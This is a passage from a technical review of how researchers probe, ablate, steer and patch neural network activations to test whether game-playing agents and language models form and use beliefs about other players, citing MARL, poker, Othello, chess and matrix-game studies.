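Agents that learn together may have little reason to infer anything about each other. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* with a game in which four agents earn reward by predicting each other's actions. Each agent observes only what its two neighbours did on the previous step. When all four learned together, even agents with no observations scored about 9 points, against almost 10 for recurrent agents with observations. The agents had settled on predictable habits. When the researchers replaced two of the four with fixed programs, the remaining agents' scores fell to between 4 and 5.

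The researchers then trained new agents alongside two fixed partners that each repeated a cycle of actions from a random starting point. Recurrent agents learned to predict these partners, memoryless ones did worse, and blind ones failed. The mutual information between the agents' hidden states and their actions was significantly higher than when all four had learned together.

This measure is closer to causal use than a probe's score because it concerns the agent's actions, but it doesn't identify what the memory contains. Mutual information also can't exceed the entropy of the actions, so an agent that always does the same thing will score close to zero whatever it remembers. Some of the increase may therefore arise because cycling partners require more varied predictions.

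In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) correct for this by dividing by the entropy that remains once the current observation is known. (A Dec-POMDP is a cooperative task in which each agent sees only part of the situation.) In their audit of 37 scenarios from popular benchmarks, the agents' actions depended on history in every scenario, but memory significantly raised the reward in only 16. The test for dependence was lenient. A scenario passed if its value was above the average for shuffled actions, which would happen about half the time with pure noise.

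In one audit of 16 Overcooked layouts, memory brought no significant gain in any of them. The agents had learned together, so each always had the same partner. In the study by Mon-Williams and colleagues, where partners varied and the agent assigned their tasks, recurrent agents clearly outperformed memoryless ones. Using Overcooked is therefore not enough to make partner modelling worthwhile, and results from one version of the game may not carry over to another.

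Experimenters can also tell the agent who its opponent is, so that it still benefits from knowing the opponent's strategy but no longer has to infer it. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, using a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1 point per round and mutual defection gives 0, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Against an opponent that always cooperates, constant defection scores 200 points and constant cooperation scores 100. Against one that cooperates first and then copies the agent's last move, constant defection scores only 2, while constant cooperation still scores 100.

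Weis and colleagues trained recurrent agents half the time against each other and half the time against simple programs with random strategies. The agents learned to cooperate with each other. They defected against each other when the researchers gave them the programs' strategies at the start and a signal for when the opponent was another learner, and also when they trained only against each other. Weis and colleagues conclude that having to infer the opponent's strategy is critical to cooperation. But the signal also lets an agent learn a separate policy for other learners, which may be enough to produce the same defection as training only against other learners.

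The study contains no probes, and adding them would not give a simple comparison. An agent that receives the opponent's strategy as input would probably also have it in its activations, so a high probe score would mean little. The design is better suited to measuring changes in behaviour than decodability.

The value of an opponent model can also vary by degrees. In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2026) gave agents a purpose-built module that predicts where an opponent is heading, so their study doesn't concern models that emerge from reward. Two agents compete for food on a grid that they can see only part of. The module improved results against opponents that were looking for food, but this advantage disappeared when food was plentiful. In agents that had trained well, it also disappeared against an opponent that only chased the agent.

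Petran and Edelkamp also blanked out the module's predictions after training. On the map with plentiful food, the agent kept the advantage that the module had given it over an ordinary agent, so the predictions had helped it learn but were no longer needed. On the map with scattered food, the agent relied on the predictions less as visibility improved. An ordinary network might also keep an estimate that was useful only during training, and a comparison of training conditions would then detect an estimate that the finished agent no longer used.

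## Interventions on the decoded representation

An intervention tests causal use directly by changing an agent's activations while the network runs. Its results need interpreting because an edit can miss a variable that the agent uses, or change the agent's play for reasons unrelated to the other player.

### Removing information

The simplest ablation removes one direction. If h is the vector of activations and w holds the probe's weights, the edited activations are

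h′ = h − (w·h)w/‖w‖².

After the edit, w·h is always zero, so the probe that relies on it gives the same answer every time. Another probe may still succeed. Suppose an agent stores its opponent's type in two units, each +1 for a loose opponent and −1 for a tight one, and the original probe uses only the first. The edit sets the first unit to zero, but a new probe can still read the type from the second.

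Iterative nullspace projection deals with such copies by repetition. The researcher trains a linear probe, removes its directions, trains another probe on what remains, and continues until no linear probe beats the most frequent answer. *LEACE* (2023) replaces this loop with a single formula, which *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) writes as

r(h) = h − Σ^{1/2} P Σ^{+1/2} (h − μ).

Here μ is the average of the activations, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each unit varies and which units vary together. Σ^{+1/2} rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out whatever covaries with the fact, and Σ^{1/2} undoes the rescaling. For a yes-or-no fact, P picks out at most one direction. In the example with two copies, the formula sets both units to their average values at once.

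After a LEACE edit, the fact has zero covariance with the activations, and no linear probe can predict it with lower expected loss than a constant guess. Of all the edits with this effect that consist of a linear map plus a constant, LEACE changes the activations least on average. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that LEACE reduces to removing a single direction when the activations average zero and the units are uncorrelated with equal variance.

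Linear erasure leaves nonlinear information in place. If an opponent's type shows only in whether its last two actions match, neither action covaries with the type. LEACE, a linear erasure method, then changes nothing, and a later layer can still compute whether the actions match.

### Steering and patching

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations:

h′ = h + αw.

Adding αw to h raises w·h by α‖w‖². To set w·h to a chosen value t, the researcher uses α = (t − w·h)/‖w‖². Ostrow and colleagues did this for several directions at once in the matching-pennies network.

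The best direction for reading a fact may be a bad one for changing it. Suppose one unit holds the opponent's type plus the number of chips in the pot, and a second unit holds the pot alone. A probe can recover the type by subtracting the second unit from the first, so its weight vector is w = (1, −1). With a tight opponent (−1) and a pot of 3, the activations are (2, 3). Steering along w until the probe outputs +1 (loose) gives (3, 2). This changes the encoded type but also reduces the encoded pot from 3 chips to 2, and the agent may react to that instead.

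A contrastive vector avoids this problem. It is the average activation with loose opponents minus the average with tight ones, which is (2, 0) if the average pot is the same size in both cases. Adding it gives (4, 3), which represents a loose opponent and an unchanged pot. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026) likewise found that, in a model that answers questions about pictures, the best direction for decoding was not the best one for intervening.

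Activation patching copies activations from another run. The researcher can copy a whole layer or only the part along a direction v of length 1:

h_B′ = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v,

where h_A comes from the run that supplies the value and h_B from the run under test. The two runs should match in everything except the fact of interest. In the card game, both could end with the agent holding Q and facing a bet, after a history that reveals a loose opponent in run A and a tight one in run B. An agent that uses the opponent's type should call after the patch, where it would otherwise have folded.

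Copying the whole hidden state also transfers everything else the agent remembers, such as its own earlier calls. Copying a single direction is more specific, but it can produce combinations of activations that never occur in play.

### Controls

Almost any large enough edit will change what a network does, so the usual control for ablation and steering is an edit of equal size in a random direction, but one random direction is not enough. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered a language model towards and away from social events in stories. At one strength, steering in a random direction lowered the measure of social events by 6.58 percentage points. Relative to this control, steering along the probe's direction raised the measure by 23.70 points, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it by 17.78. The paper cautions that the effect of a single random direction does not show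 what arbitrary directions do in general. Steering along a probe direction for an unrelated fact, such as the size of the pot, would be a stricter control, because the network is more likely to respond to such a direction than to a random one.

The matching control for patching is a patch from a run that has the same type of opponent but differs in other ways. If this patch also changes the action, the effect does not come from the opponent's type.

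The experiment also needs cases in which the action should stay the same. In the card game, these occur when the agent holds J, which loses to any card the opponent can hold, or K, which beats any of them.

| Agent's card | Best response to a tight opponent's bet | Best response to a loose opponent's bet |
|---|---|---|
| J | fold | fold |
| Q | fold | call |
| K | call | call |

An edit from "tight" to "loose" should therefore change the action only when the agent holds Q. If the agent also starts calling with J, the edit has made the agent more likely to call in general. If it starts folding with K, the edit has probably damaged its play.

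### Probe accuracy and importance

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether accurate probes find information that a network needs. They used iterative nullspace projection to remove six grammatical and semantic properties from BERT's activations, then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Before any removal it was right 94% of the time, because in this experiment it could see the word it had to predict.

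| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
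| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes found the starts and ends of phrases with over 80% accuracy, but removing this information did not harm BERT's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use it only before the layer they edited.

The random control matters most in the first row. Removing grammatical relations does severe damage, but it takes out 738 of 768 directions, and removing 738 random directions does nearly as much. As a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the network the erased property back as an extra input and retrained its final step. Accuracy recovered fully for four of the properties and almost fully, to 92.7%, for detailed part of speech. For grammatical relations it recovered only to 73.8%, which means that erasing them had also removed other information.

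Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with importance, but raw accuracy is a poor measure of decodability because always answering "not a name" is right 86% of the time. Recovery, which corrects for the most frequent answer, has a rank correlation of 0.6 with the loss in word accuracy. Six properties are too few to establish or rule out a correlation of that size. The phrase boundaries are better evidence because they show directly that a network can carry readable information it doesn't need at that layer.

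### Patches that open a dormant pathway

A patch can change a network's output through a route that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network of three hidden units. For an input x, the units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The first unit copies the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries the input through to the output.

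Now let the input be 1 and patch from a run in which it is 5, along the direction halfway between the first two units, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The formula for patching gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. This is the output the network gives for an input of 5, although the patch did not change the third unit, which normally determines the output. The difference between the runs along v came from the first unit, and the patch transferred it to the second unit, which changed the output.

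Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go shopping and John then hands something to an unnamed person, the model fills in "Mary". They searched one layer for the direction that, when patched, most shifted the model's preference toward "John". Patching the best direction cut the preference for the correct name by 46.7%, although patching the entire layer did not reduce it. When they removed the part of the direction that does not affect the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. They also patched a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer of a transformer adds its output. This cut the preference by 140.7%, which reversed it on average, and still cut it by 127.5% after they removed the corresponding part.

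Makelov and colleagues call the misleading case an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label and argue that such directions are facts about how networks represent information. They point out that the third unit in the small network also fails the check, though everyone agrees it is the real route. Changes in which the second and third units cancel out do not affect the output, and part of the third unit's direction consists of such a change. Without that part, the patch produces 1.8 instead of 5. Wu and colleagues also find the GPT-2 evidence weak because the patch changed only 4.2% of the model's answers. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a large shift in preference matters even if few answers change, since several parts of a network often contribute to the same signal.

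For a game-playing agent, a more useful comparison is between patching a single direction in a layer and patching the whole layer with activations from the same run. If patching the direction changes the action but patching the whole layer does not, the direction's effect is not part of what the layer normally contributes. The risk of finding such a direction is greatest when researchers search for the one that changes the action most.

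### When the action does not change

If an edit has no effect, the agent may not use the information, as with phrase boundaries in BERT. But there are other explanations, which researchers can often test.

The policy may not use the edited direction. In Matiisen and colleagues' landmark agents, the second hidden layer has 128 units and feeds five output values, so at least 123 of its 128 independent directions have no effect on the output. A probe can use any of them. A researcher can check whether the probe's direction affects the output by multiplying it by the output weights, without running the agent. In earlier layers, the effect depends on what later layers do with the direction. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) wrote a direction into a transformer's eighth layer, which raised the probability of an unrelated word by a factor of 1.1. Adding a tenth-layer unit that responds to the direction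 increased this factor to 3.5.

The network may have other copies of the information. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, that moved through a small maze towards a goal. There was no other player, and the model saw the whole maze as text. A nonlinear probe identified the contents of about 70% of squares from the model's activations.

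The main patching experiments used pairs of mazes that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, where the best moves were different and the model chose well in both. Copying activations from one maze to the other at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, which covered three layers and four places in the text, including the squares that differed. Copying all layers at once always changed the move, provided the patch covered the text of the maze or the last position before the answer. In other pairs, where the best move was the same in both mazes, patching never changed the model's move in 144 attempts.

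Arghal and colleagues conclude that the information is spread across layers. A patch at one layer leaves the original maze readable at other layers, and a patch after the model has finished reasoning leaves in place its written reasoning, which may already contain the move. The success of the all-layer patches shows less than it seems to, because replacing every layer's activations for the maze text comes close to giving the model a different maze. Replacing them at the last position also replaces the final layer's activations, from which the model computes its answer. The experiment shows that single-layer patches can fail even when the agent certainly depends on the information, but it does not locate the representation that the agent uses.

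An edit can also fail because it comes too late. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steered a language model to act more independently. The model asked significantly fewer questions when it was steered while reading its instructions, but steering it only while it wrote its reply had no significant effect. A game-playing agent may similarly commit to a plan before the researcher edits its estimate of the opponent.

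Finally, the agent's best action may be the same against both types of opponent, as when the agent holds K. A researcher should therefore first find situations in which the unedited agent acts differently against the two types, and test the edit there.

Ablation and steering can give different results. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of language models' medical errors, erasing the decoded information with LEACE lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, an effect specific to that direction, but adding a fixed vector did not correct the errors. Steering may fail because adding one fixed vector is too crude an intervention, even when the network uses the representation.

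A null result is more convincing if the same method works for another fact in the same network. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) gives an example of successful steering in a network that had learned to predict legal moves in Othello, a board game in which players capture discs by turning them over. The researchers changed the colour of one disc in the network's internal board by adding the probe's weights at every layer, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors was 2.72 without the edit and 0.10 with it.

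### When the action changes

If editing the decoded representation changes the agent's action, the edit may have changed the agent's estimate of the other player, changed the agent's own goal, or damaged the network. Counting changed actions cannot distinguish between these explanations.

A test on the landmark agents can separate the first two. Suppose an agent is heading for landmark 3, one partner for landmark 1, and the other for landmark 2. If the researcher swaps the partners' decoded destinations, landmark 3 is still free and the agent should keep going. If it turns round, the edit has probably changed the agent's own destination. If the researcher instead changes the first partner's decoded destination to landmark 3, the agent should switch to landmark 1, which is now free.

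Damaging the network usually makes play worse, so a fall in reward after an edit is weak evidence that the agent used the decoded fact. Ostrow and colleagues' edit had this problem because it reduced the network to the level of random play. A change in play towards the best response to the new estimate is much harder to explain as damage.

Steering can improve a model's accuracy without making it use its input better. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, probes identified the higher of two objects in a picture with 94% accuracy, but the model itself was right only 58.5% of the time. Steering raised the model's accuracy to 79%. It gave about the same improvement when the researchers replaced the picture with a blank grey image, so the improvement can't have come from better use of the picture. For an agent that plays against others, the equivalent check is to erase the opponent's past behaviour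 from the agent's observations and repeat the steering.

An edit can also affect more than its label suggests. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* tested vectors for five traits, and all five mainly made the model more independent and less deferential. Any one vector's label would have seemed accurate if that vector had been tested alone.

A probe's direction may also be only partly relevant to a model's answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) removed a probe's direction for whether a statement is true, which changed a language model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements. The paper then divided the model's activations into 16,384 features. Removing the 16 features that were both aligned with the probe and influential for the answer changed the model's behaviour on 12.1% of statements, compared with 6.8% for the 16 features most aligned with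 the probe and 0.7% for random features. The probe's direction mixed features that mattered for the answer with others that mattered much less.

### A partner's goal in a corridor world

In *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, a blog post about a small personal project, Cao (2026) tried to steer an agent's representation of its partner's goal. Two agents start at the bottom of a 9-by-7 grid and must reach goals at the top through three narrow corridors. Each agent observes its own goal but not its partner's, and both receive a penalty if they collide in a corridor. The agents use a recurrent network whose memory preserves the grid's spatial layout.

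A linear probe on an agent's memory predicted which corridor the partner would take. The probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.344 at the start, about chance, to 0.903 by step five. Cao then added the probe's weight vector for one corridor to the memory during play, scaled to match the size of the memory state. The agent's action probabilities shifted slightly at that step, but its route did not change. Only the vector for the right-hand corridor had a larger effect than a random vector, by a factor of 1.35.

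Cao's explanation is that the policy doesn't read the direction the probe found. This is plausible, because the memory passes through several nonlinear steps before the network chooses an action, but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. The agent sees its partner again at the next step, which may correct the false belief before it affects the route. The partner's corridor may also make no difference to the agent's best action. For example, an agent bound for the left-hand corridor has no reason to change its route when its partner appears to choose the right-hand corridor instead of the centre one. A more sensitive test would make the partner appear to be heading for the agent's own corridor and check whether the agent waits.

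The high F1 score also needs an observation baseline. By step five, the partner may already be standing in front of its corridor, in which case the probe could succeed just by decoding the partner's position.

Cao raises a different concern, that the decoded intent might be an artefact of the two agents sharing one set of weights. The weights are the same in every episode, so they cannot reveal a partner's goal in a particular episode. But sharing them means both agents follow the same policy, so features that an agent uses to plan its own route may also respond to a partner on a similar route. A probe could then read the partner's corridor from features that were useful only for the agent's own navigation.

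Cao also added a direction associated with dishes to the memory of an existing Overcooked agent, and the team's score dropped by 20 points. As Cao acknowledges, this result can't show what the agent perceived after the edit. The edit didn't specify where the dish was or who was holding it, so the score may have dropped just because the edit damaged the agent.

### Beliefs about two interacting agents

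Ehrlich and colleagues obtained a much clearer result in a transformer that predicts the actions of two simple simulated agents. They could calculate exactly what an ideal observer would believe about each agent's hidden state. They replaced the network's belief about one agent with one from another sequence and left its belief about the other agent unchanged. The target was the prediction an ideal observer would make with this new pair of beliefs.

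Ehrlich and colleagues measured success as

share of the gap closed = 1 − KL(edited prediction ‖ target) / KL(unedited prediction ‖ target).

A value of 1 means the edited network predicts exactly what the ideal observer would, and 0 means the edit brought its predictions no closer to the observer's. In the main experiment, the edits closed about 98% of the gap.

The choice of direction was crucial. Instead of inverting their probes, the researchers fitted a model in the opposite direction, which predicts the activations h from the beliefs b₁ and b₂ about the two agents:

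h ≈ c + E₁b₁ + E₂b₂.

To change the belief about the first agent from b₁ to b₁′, Ehrlich and colleagues added E₁(b₁′ − b₁) to the activations. Like the contrastive vector in the pot example, E₁ describes how the activations change with the belief. Edits based on the inverted probes failed. They suggest that probes sometimes rely on directions that vary with the belief but have little influence on the output.

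Partial edits strengthen the result. Moving a belief only part of the way shifted the network's prediction toward the corresponding intermediate value, and each edit closed between 81% and 99% of the gap. If the edits were simply damaging the network, its predictions would not shift so precisely.

The method did not work for every pair of agents. When the pair included a different kind of simulated agent, edits closed between 69% and 90% of the gap in three cases. In a fourth, for unknown reasons, the edited prediction was further from the target than the unedited one, for a score of −41%.

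The successful edits show that the network's output depends on the decoded beliefs. However, they were applied after the last layer, where only a rescaling and the output weights remain, so they do not show how the network forms its beliefs or uses them in earlier layers. The network also only makes predictions and has no reward or actions of its own, so the experiment cannot show that a belief about another agent guides a best response.

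Researchers can also build a predictor whose beliefs are easy to edit. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, trained a network to predict where simulated pedestrians are going. The network first estimates each pedestrian's preferences and which places the pedestrian believes are open, and it was trained on the true values of both. The part that predicts the destination receives only these estimates and a summary of the current walk. Changing the estimated preferences shifted the predictions towards places that matched them, and marking a place as closed lowered its predicted probability. This method avoids most of the problems with directions and copies, but the researchers built the separate estimates into the network, so the results provide little evidence about what training on reward alone produces.

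### Player types in Othello and skill in chess

In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin studied a hidden trait of Othello players, a preference for one of the four corners. He generated five million games in which players took the legal square closest to their favoured corner in 80% of moves and otherwise moved at random. A network trained to predict these moves learned the preference, and a linear probe identified the favoured corner with up to 99% accuracy.

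Baldwin also had a good baseline, which was to probe a network trained only on unbiased games. Discs pile up in the favoured corner, so a probe can detect the preference from the board position alone. The baseline probes reached 93%, leaving a six-point difference that might reflect an explicit estimate of the player's type.

Steering that estimate only partly worked. Baldwin could make the network's most likely move the one closest to a different corner, but the original most likely move remained more likely than the other legal moves. He could not fully reverse a preference to the opposite corner. Even this partial change required edits at several layers, and stronger edits made all moves about equally likely, including illegal ones.

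The edit also disturbed the network's internal representation of the board, which later layers gradually restored. Baldwin concludes that either the network or the probe had not separated the player's type from the position of the discs. The restored board may also have given the network a second source of information about the original preference. Edits to individual discs worked almost perfectly in the Othello networks, so the difficulty was with this trait, not with steering in general.

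Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, had more success with players' skill. He trained transformers to predict the next character in the records of 16 million human chess games. A linear probe on the larger network classified the player with the white pieces as rated below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network of the same size.

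Karvonen subtracted the average activations in 2,000 low-skill games from those in 2,000 high-skill games. He then added or subtracted the resulting vector while the network played against Stockfish, a chess program, at its weakest setting. Some games began from the normal position and others after 20 random moves. The table shows the larger network's win rates, with a draw counting as half a win.

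| Starting position | No edit | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The losses after subtraction could be due to damage, although Karvonen kept more than 98% of the network's moves legal. The improvement after random moves is more informative. Karvonen suggests that the network infers from the random moves that the players are weak, and so predicts weak moves. His probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill, which supports this. Adding the skill vector would then correct the estimate and let the network use abilities it already had. The small improvement from the normal position fits this explanation, because those games did not begin with random moves that suggested weak play.

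This is good evidence that the network uses an estimate of skill, but the estimate is of the player whose moves it is imitating, which is the network itself when it plays. An opponent model would estimate the other side's skill and change how the network plays against them. To test for one, a researcher could lower only the estimate of the opponent's skill and check whether the network more often plays risky moves that only a weak opponent would fail to punish.

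## Language models in games and belief stories

A language model can answer questions as well as choose actions, so researchers can ask it what it expects another player to do. They can compare its answer, the estimate a probe decodes from its activations, and the action it takes. Sobotka and colleagues made this comparison in three kinds of game. Other researchers have studied models that read short stories and answer questions about what the characters believe.

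### Three games and two ways of measuring a belief

Sobotka and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, which are general-purpose models with public weights. Unlike Kamel and colleagues, who trained a transformer on poker records, they gave the models no further training on the games. In each prompt, they provided the rules and the history of play and asked only for the next action.

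In the simplest game, two players repeatedly choose A or B at the same time, with payoffs drawn at random between 0 and 10. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability that the model has to work out. The second game extends Kuhn's three-card poker to three players, 20 cards and up to three rounds of betting. In the third, a party game called The Chameleon, three of the four players know a secret word, while the fourth, the chameleon, knows only that it is one of 16 candidates. Each player says one related word, and then everyone votes on who the chameleon is.

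The researchers trained linear probes on the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model chose its action. To get the model's stated belief, they gave it the same information and asked a question, such as which card an opponent was most likely to hold. They did this for the opponent's probability of playing A, an opponent's card, the chameleon's identity and the secret word. They also tested the Nash equilibrium of a matrix game, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. The equilibrium follows from the payoffs, so decoding it is not evidence of an opponent model.

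### Decoded beliefs were usually more accurate than stated ones

The probes beat the models' own answers on four of the five facts, but not on the secret word. For the secret word, the researchers compared the activations with the model's own vectors for the candidate words instead of training an ordinary probe, because the candidates change from game to game.

Sobotka and colleagues conclude that the models hold more accurate beliefs than they report. But the comparison favours the probes, which learned from many games with the true answers attached. Suppose an opponent has played A in both of the first two rounds. The observed frequency of A is 100%, but the researchers drew the opponents' strategies evenly from all probabilities, so the best estimate after k plays of A in n rounds is

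(k + 1)/(n + 2),

which here is 75%. A probe can learn this correction from its training games. The model doesn't know how the researchers chose the opponents, and some of its answers were fractions such as 4/6, which look like simple counts. In poker, a probe trained on 1,300 hands can similarly learn what a large bet from these particular players usually means. It would be fairer to correct the models' stated answers using the same training games before comparing them with the probes.

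The linear baseline on raw observations is more informative. It predicted the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did, but fell well short of the probe on the equilibrium and the opponent's type. In one game, the prompt lists the first type as playing A 28% of the time and the second type 63%, so frequent As point to the second type. In another game the percentages may be reversed, so that frequent As point to the first. A linear predictor can't combine the history with the stated percentages, but the probe on Llama's activations could identify the type. Llama must therefore have done at least part of the comparison itself. This is the study's best evidence that a model computes something about its opponent beyond a tally of actions, although the researchers ran this baseline only for Llama and only in the matrix games.

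The estimates decoded from Llama also changed with new evidence, by about the right amount in early rounds but by too little later. With the percentages above, each A should divide the odds of the first type by 0.63/0.28 = 2.25 under Bayes' rule, no matter how long the game has lasted. By round 10, the correlation between the actual changes and those required by Bayes' rule had fallen to less than half its initial value. The stated beliefs also became less consistent with Bayes' rule, so the probes are probably not the only cause of this decline.

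### Steering the decoded belief

Sobotka and colleagues also steered the models with the probe's weights and compared the resulting choices with those the models made when the opponent was actually different. In the matrix games, steering moved the models towards those choices in about 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. In poker, it did so in about 50% of trials for gpt-oss, and in The Chameleon it also had no more effect than chance.

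The 70% figure suggests that the decoded direction influences play, but the evidence is modest. The measure counts any movement towards the target, however small, and the researchers compared it with a 50% chance rate rather than with steering in random directions. An edit that only made the model less decisive would also move it towards any target less extreme than its original choice.

The weak effects elsewhere don't show that the models don't use their beliefs either. Ehrlich and colleagues found with their inverted probes that a direction that works well for reading a belief may work poorly for changing it. The researchers also steered at the layer where the probe worked best. For the opponent's strategy in Llama, this was layer 10 of 80, so later layers could still read the opponent's real actions from the prompt and correct the estimate. In poker, the target came from hands in which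 the opponent held a higher card and bet accordingly. The bets in those hands were therefore different too, and changing only the model's estimate of the card might not reproduce its response to them.

### How much the models could have earned

Without intervening on the model, Sobotka and colleagues calculated the best response to the strategy that the probe had decoded in each matrix game. This response had a higher expected payoff than the model's own play in about 95% of games. The result held when the model always took its most likely action, so occasional random choices aren't the only cause of its lower payoff. Llama achieved just 34.4% of the possible improvement over random play.

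The researchers interpret this as a gap between belief and action. However, the opponent's choice often doesn't affect which action is best in these games. With random payoffs, A is better than B half the time when the opponent plays A and, independently, half the time when the opponent plays B. The same action is therefore better in both cases in half of all games.

We can also calculate how well a player would do by ignoring the history and assuming that the opponent is equally likely to play either action. Let d_A be how much more A pays than B when the opponent plays A, d_B the same difference when the opponent plays B, and p the opponent's probability of playing A. The best response earns, on average,

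|p·d_A + (1 − p)·d_B| / 2

more than a random choice. The player who ignores the opponent chooses A whenever d_A + d_B is positive. If payoffs and opponents' strategies are uniformly distributed, as in the probing experiment, this player achieves 87% of the possible improvement. Even if every opponent always repeated a single action, the figure would be 70%.

Llama could therefore have gained about four fifths of what it missed without any estimate of its opponent. Its main problem in these games was comparing payoffs rather than using a belief about another player. Part of the problem was a preference for the letter A. When A was the best response to the decoded belief, Llama often gave it a probability above 90%, but it gave B much less when B was best. Llama still preferred A when the researchers listed B first.

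Another of their experiments supports this explanation. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' choices considerably but did not consistently raise their payoffs. If the only problem had been that the belief did not affect their decisions, stating it in the prompt should have helped.

### Good play when the opponent's type is hardest to decode

Sobotka and colleagues also varied how hard it was to identify the opponent's type. In the one-hop condition, which is the easiest, the prompt gives each type's probability of playing A. In the two-hop condition, these probabilities depend on whether a round is labelled red or blue. In the three-hop condition, the prompt gives only a payoff matrix for each type, so the model has to work out the equilibrium strategy for each matrix and then identify which one the opponent's actions resemble.

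For the larger models, probes identified the type with more than 75% accuracy in the one-hop condition and less than 65% in the two-hop condition. Accuracy in the three-hop condition was no better and sometimes close to chance. A nonlinear probe showed the same decline. The share of the models' choices that were best responses also fell from one hop to two, but it rose to 94% for Llama and 86% for Qwen in the three-hop condition, where the type was least decodable.

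The researchers suggest that in the three-hop condition the models choose directly from the history and the payoffs, without representing the type. They also suggest that the extra strategies listed in the other prompts may mislead the models.

The game itself may offer a simpler explanation. The opponent apparently plays its type's equilibrium strategy, since that is how the model is supposed to recognise the type. In these games one player's gain is the other's loss, so an equilibrium strategy that mixes both actions leaves the other player indifferent between their own two actions. In the example prompt that Sobotka and colleagues give, the first type plays A 50.5% of the time in equilibrium, and both of the model's actions earn an average of 6.37 points. The second type plays A 70% of the time, and both actions earn an average of 6.14 points. Both actions are therefore best responses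 to either type, just as calling and folding are worth the same against the opponent that bluffs one time in three.

In such games the reported rate depends on how the researchers' program handles ties. If the program counts A as the best response, for example, Llama's preference for A would produce a high rate. The models did score well where the type was hard to decode, but this dissociation may show only that the type was irrelevant to the choice.

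### An unused belief or no belief

Sobotka and colleagues anticipate the objection that the probe may extract something the model never treats as a belief. They reply that they define an internal belief as the most accurate estimate a linear probe can decode, whether or not the model uses it. They add that the rest of the network could easily read whatever a linear probe finds, and argue that a model that bases its choice on something else has failed to convert belief into action.

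By this definition, a gap exists whenever a model plays worse than its decodable information allows. But an opponent model has to guide the agent's choices, and there is only weak evidence that a model of the opponent's strategy does so here. The predictor trained on raw observations estimated this strategy almost as well as the probe did, so best responses to its estimates should have scored almost as high. The 95% result therefore shows that the models played worse than the information in their prompts allowed, but it does not show that they formed an estimate of the strategy and then failed to use it.

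The researchers found the same gap for the model's stated beliefs, which can be read without a probe. A best response to those beliefs would also have earned a higher payoff than the model's actual play. The model can therefore produce a useful estimate when asked, but it may not compute that estimate when it is only choosing between A and B.

The case that Llama has a belief it doesn't use is stronger for the opponent's type, because its activations contain the result of a comparison that a linear predictor couldn't make. The researchers trained probes at different layers to see how this information relates to the choice. In Llama, the type probe's accuracy jumped at around layer 30, and a probe for the model's next action improved between layers 35 and 40. We would expect this order if the model first inferred the type and then used it, but it doesn't show that the later change depended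 on the earlier one.

In the appendix, the researchers also report what they call a statistical mediation analysis, which correlates the decoded probability that the opponent would play A with the model's own probability of playing A. The correlation stayed below 0.15 for Llama and Qwen and below 0.4 for gpt-oss. They explain that even perfect play would produce a correlation near zero, because the same belief favours A under some payoffs and B under others. A more useful analysis would correlate the model's choice with the payoff difference that the decoded belief b implies, b·d_A + (1 − b)·d_B.

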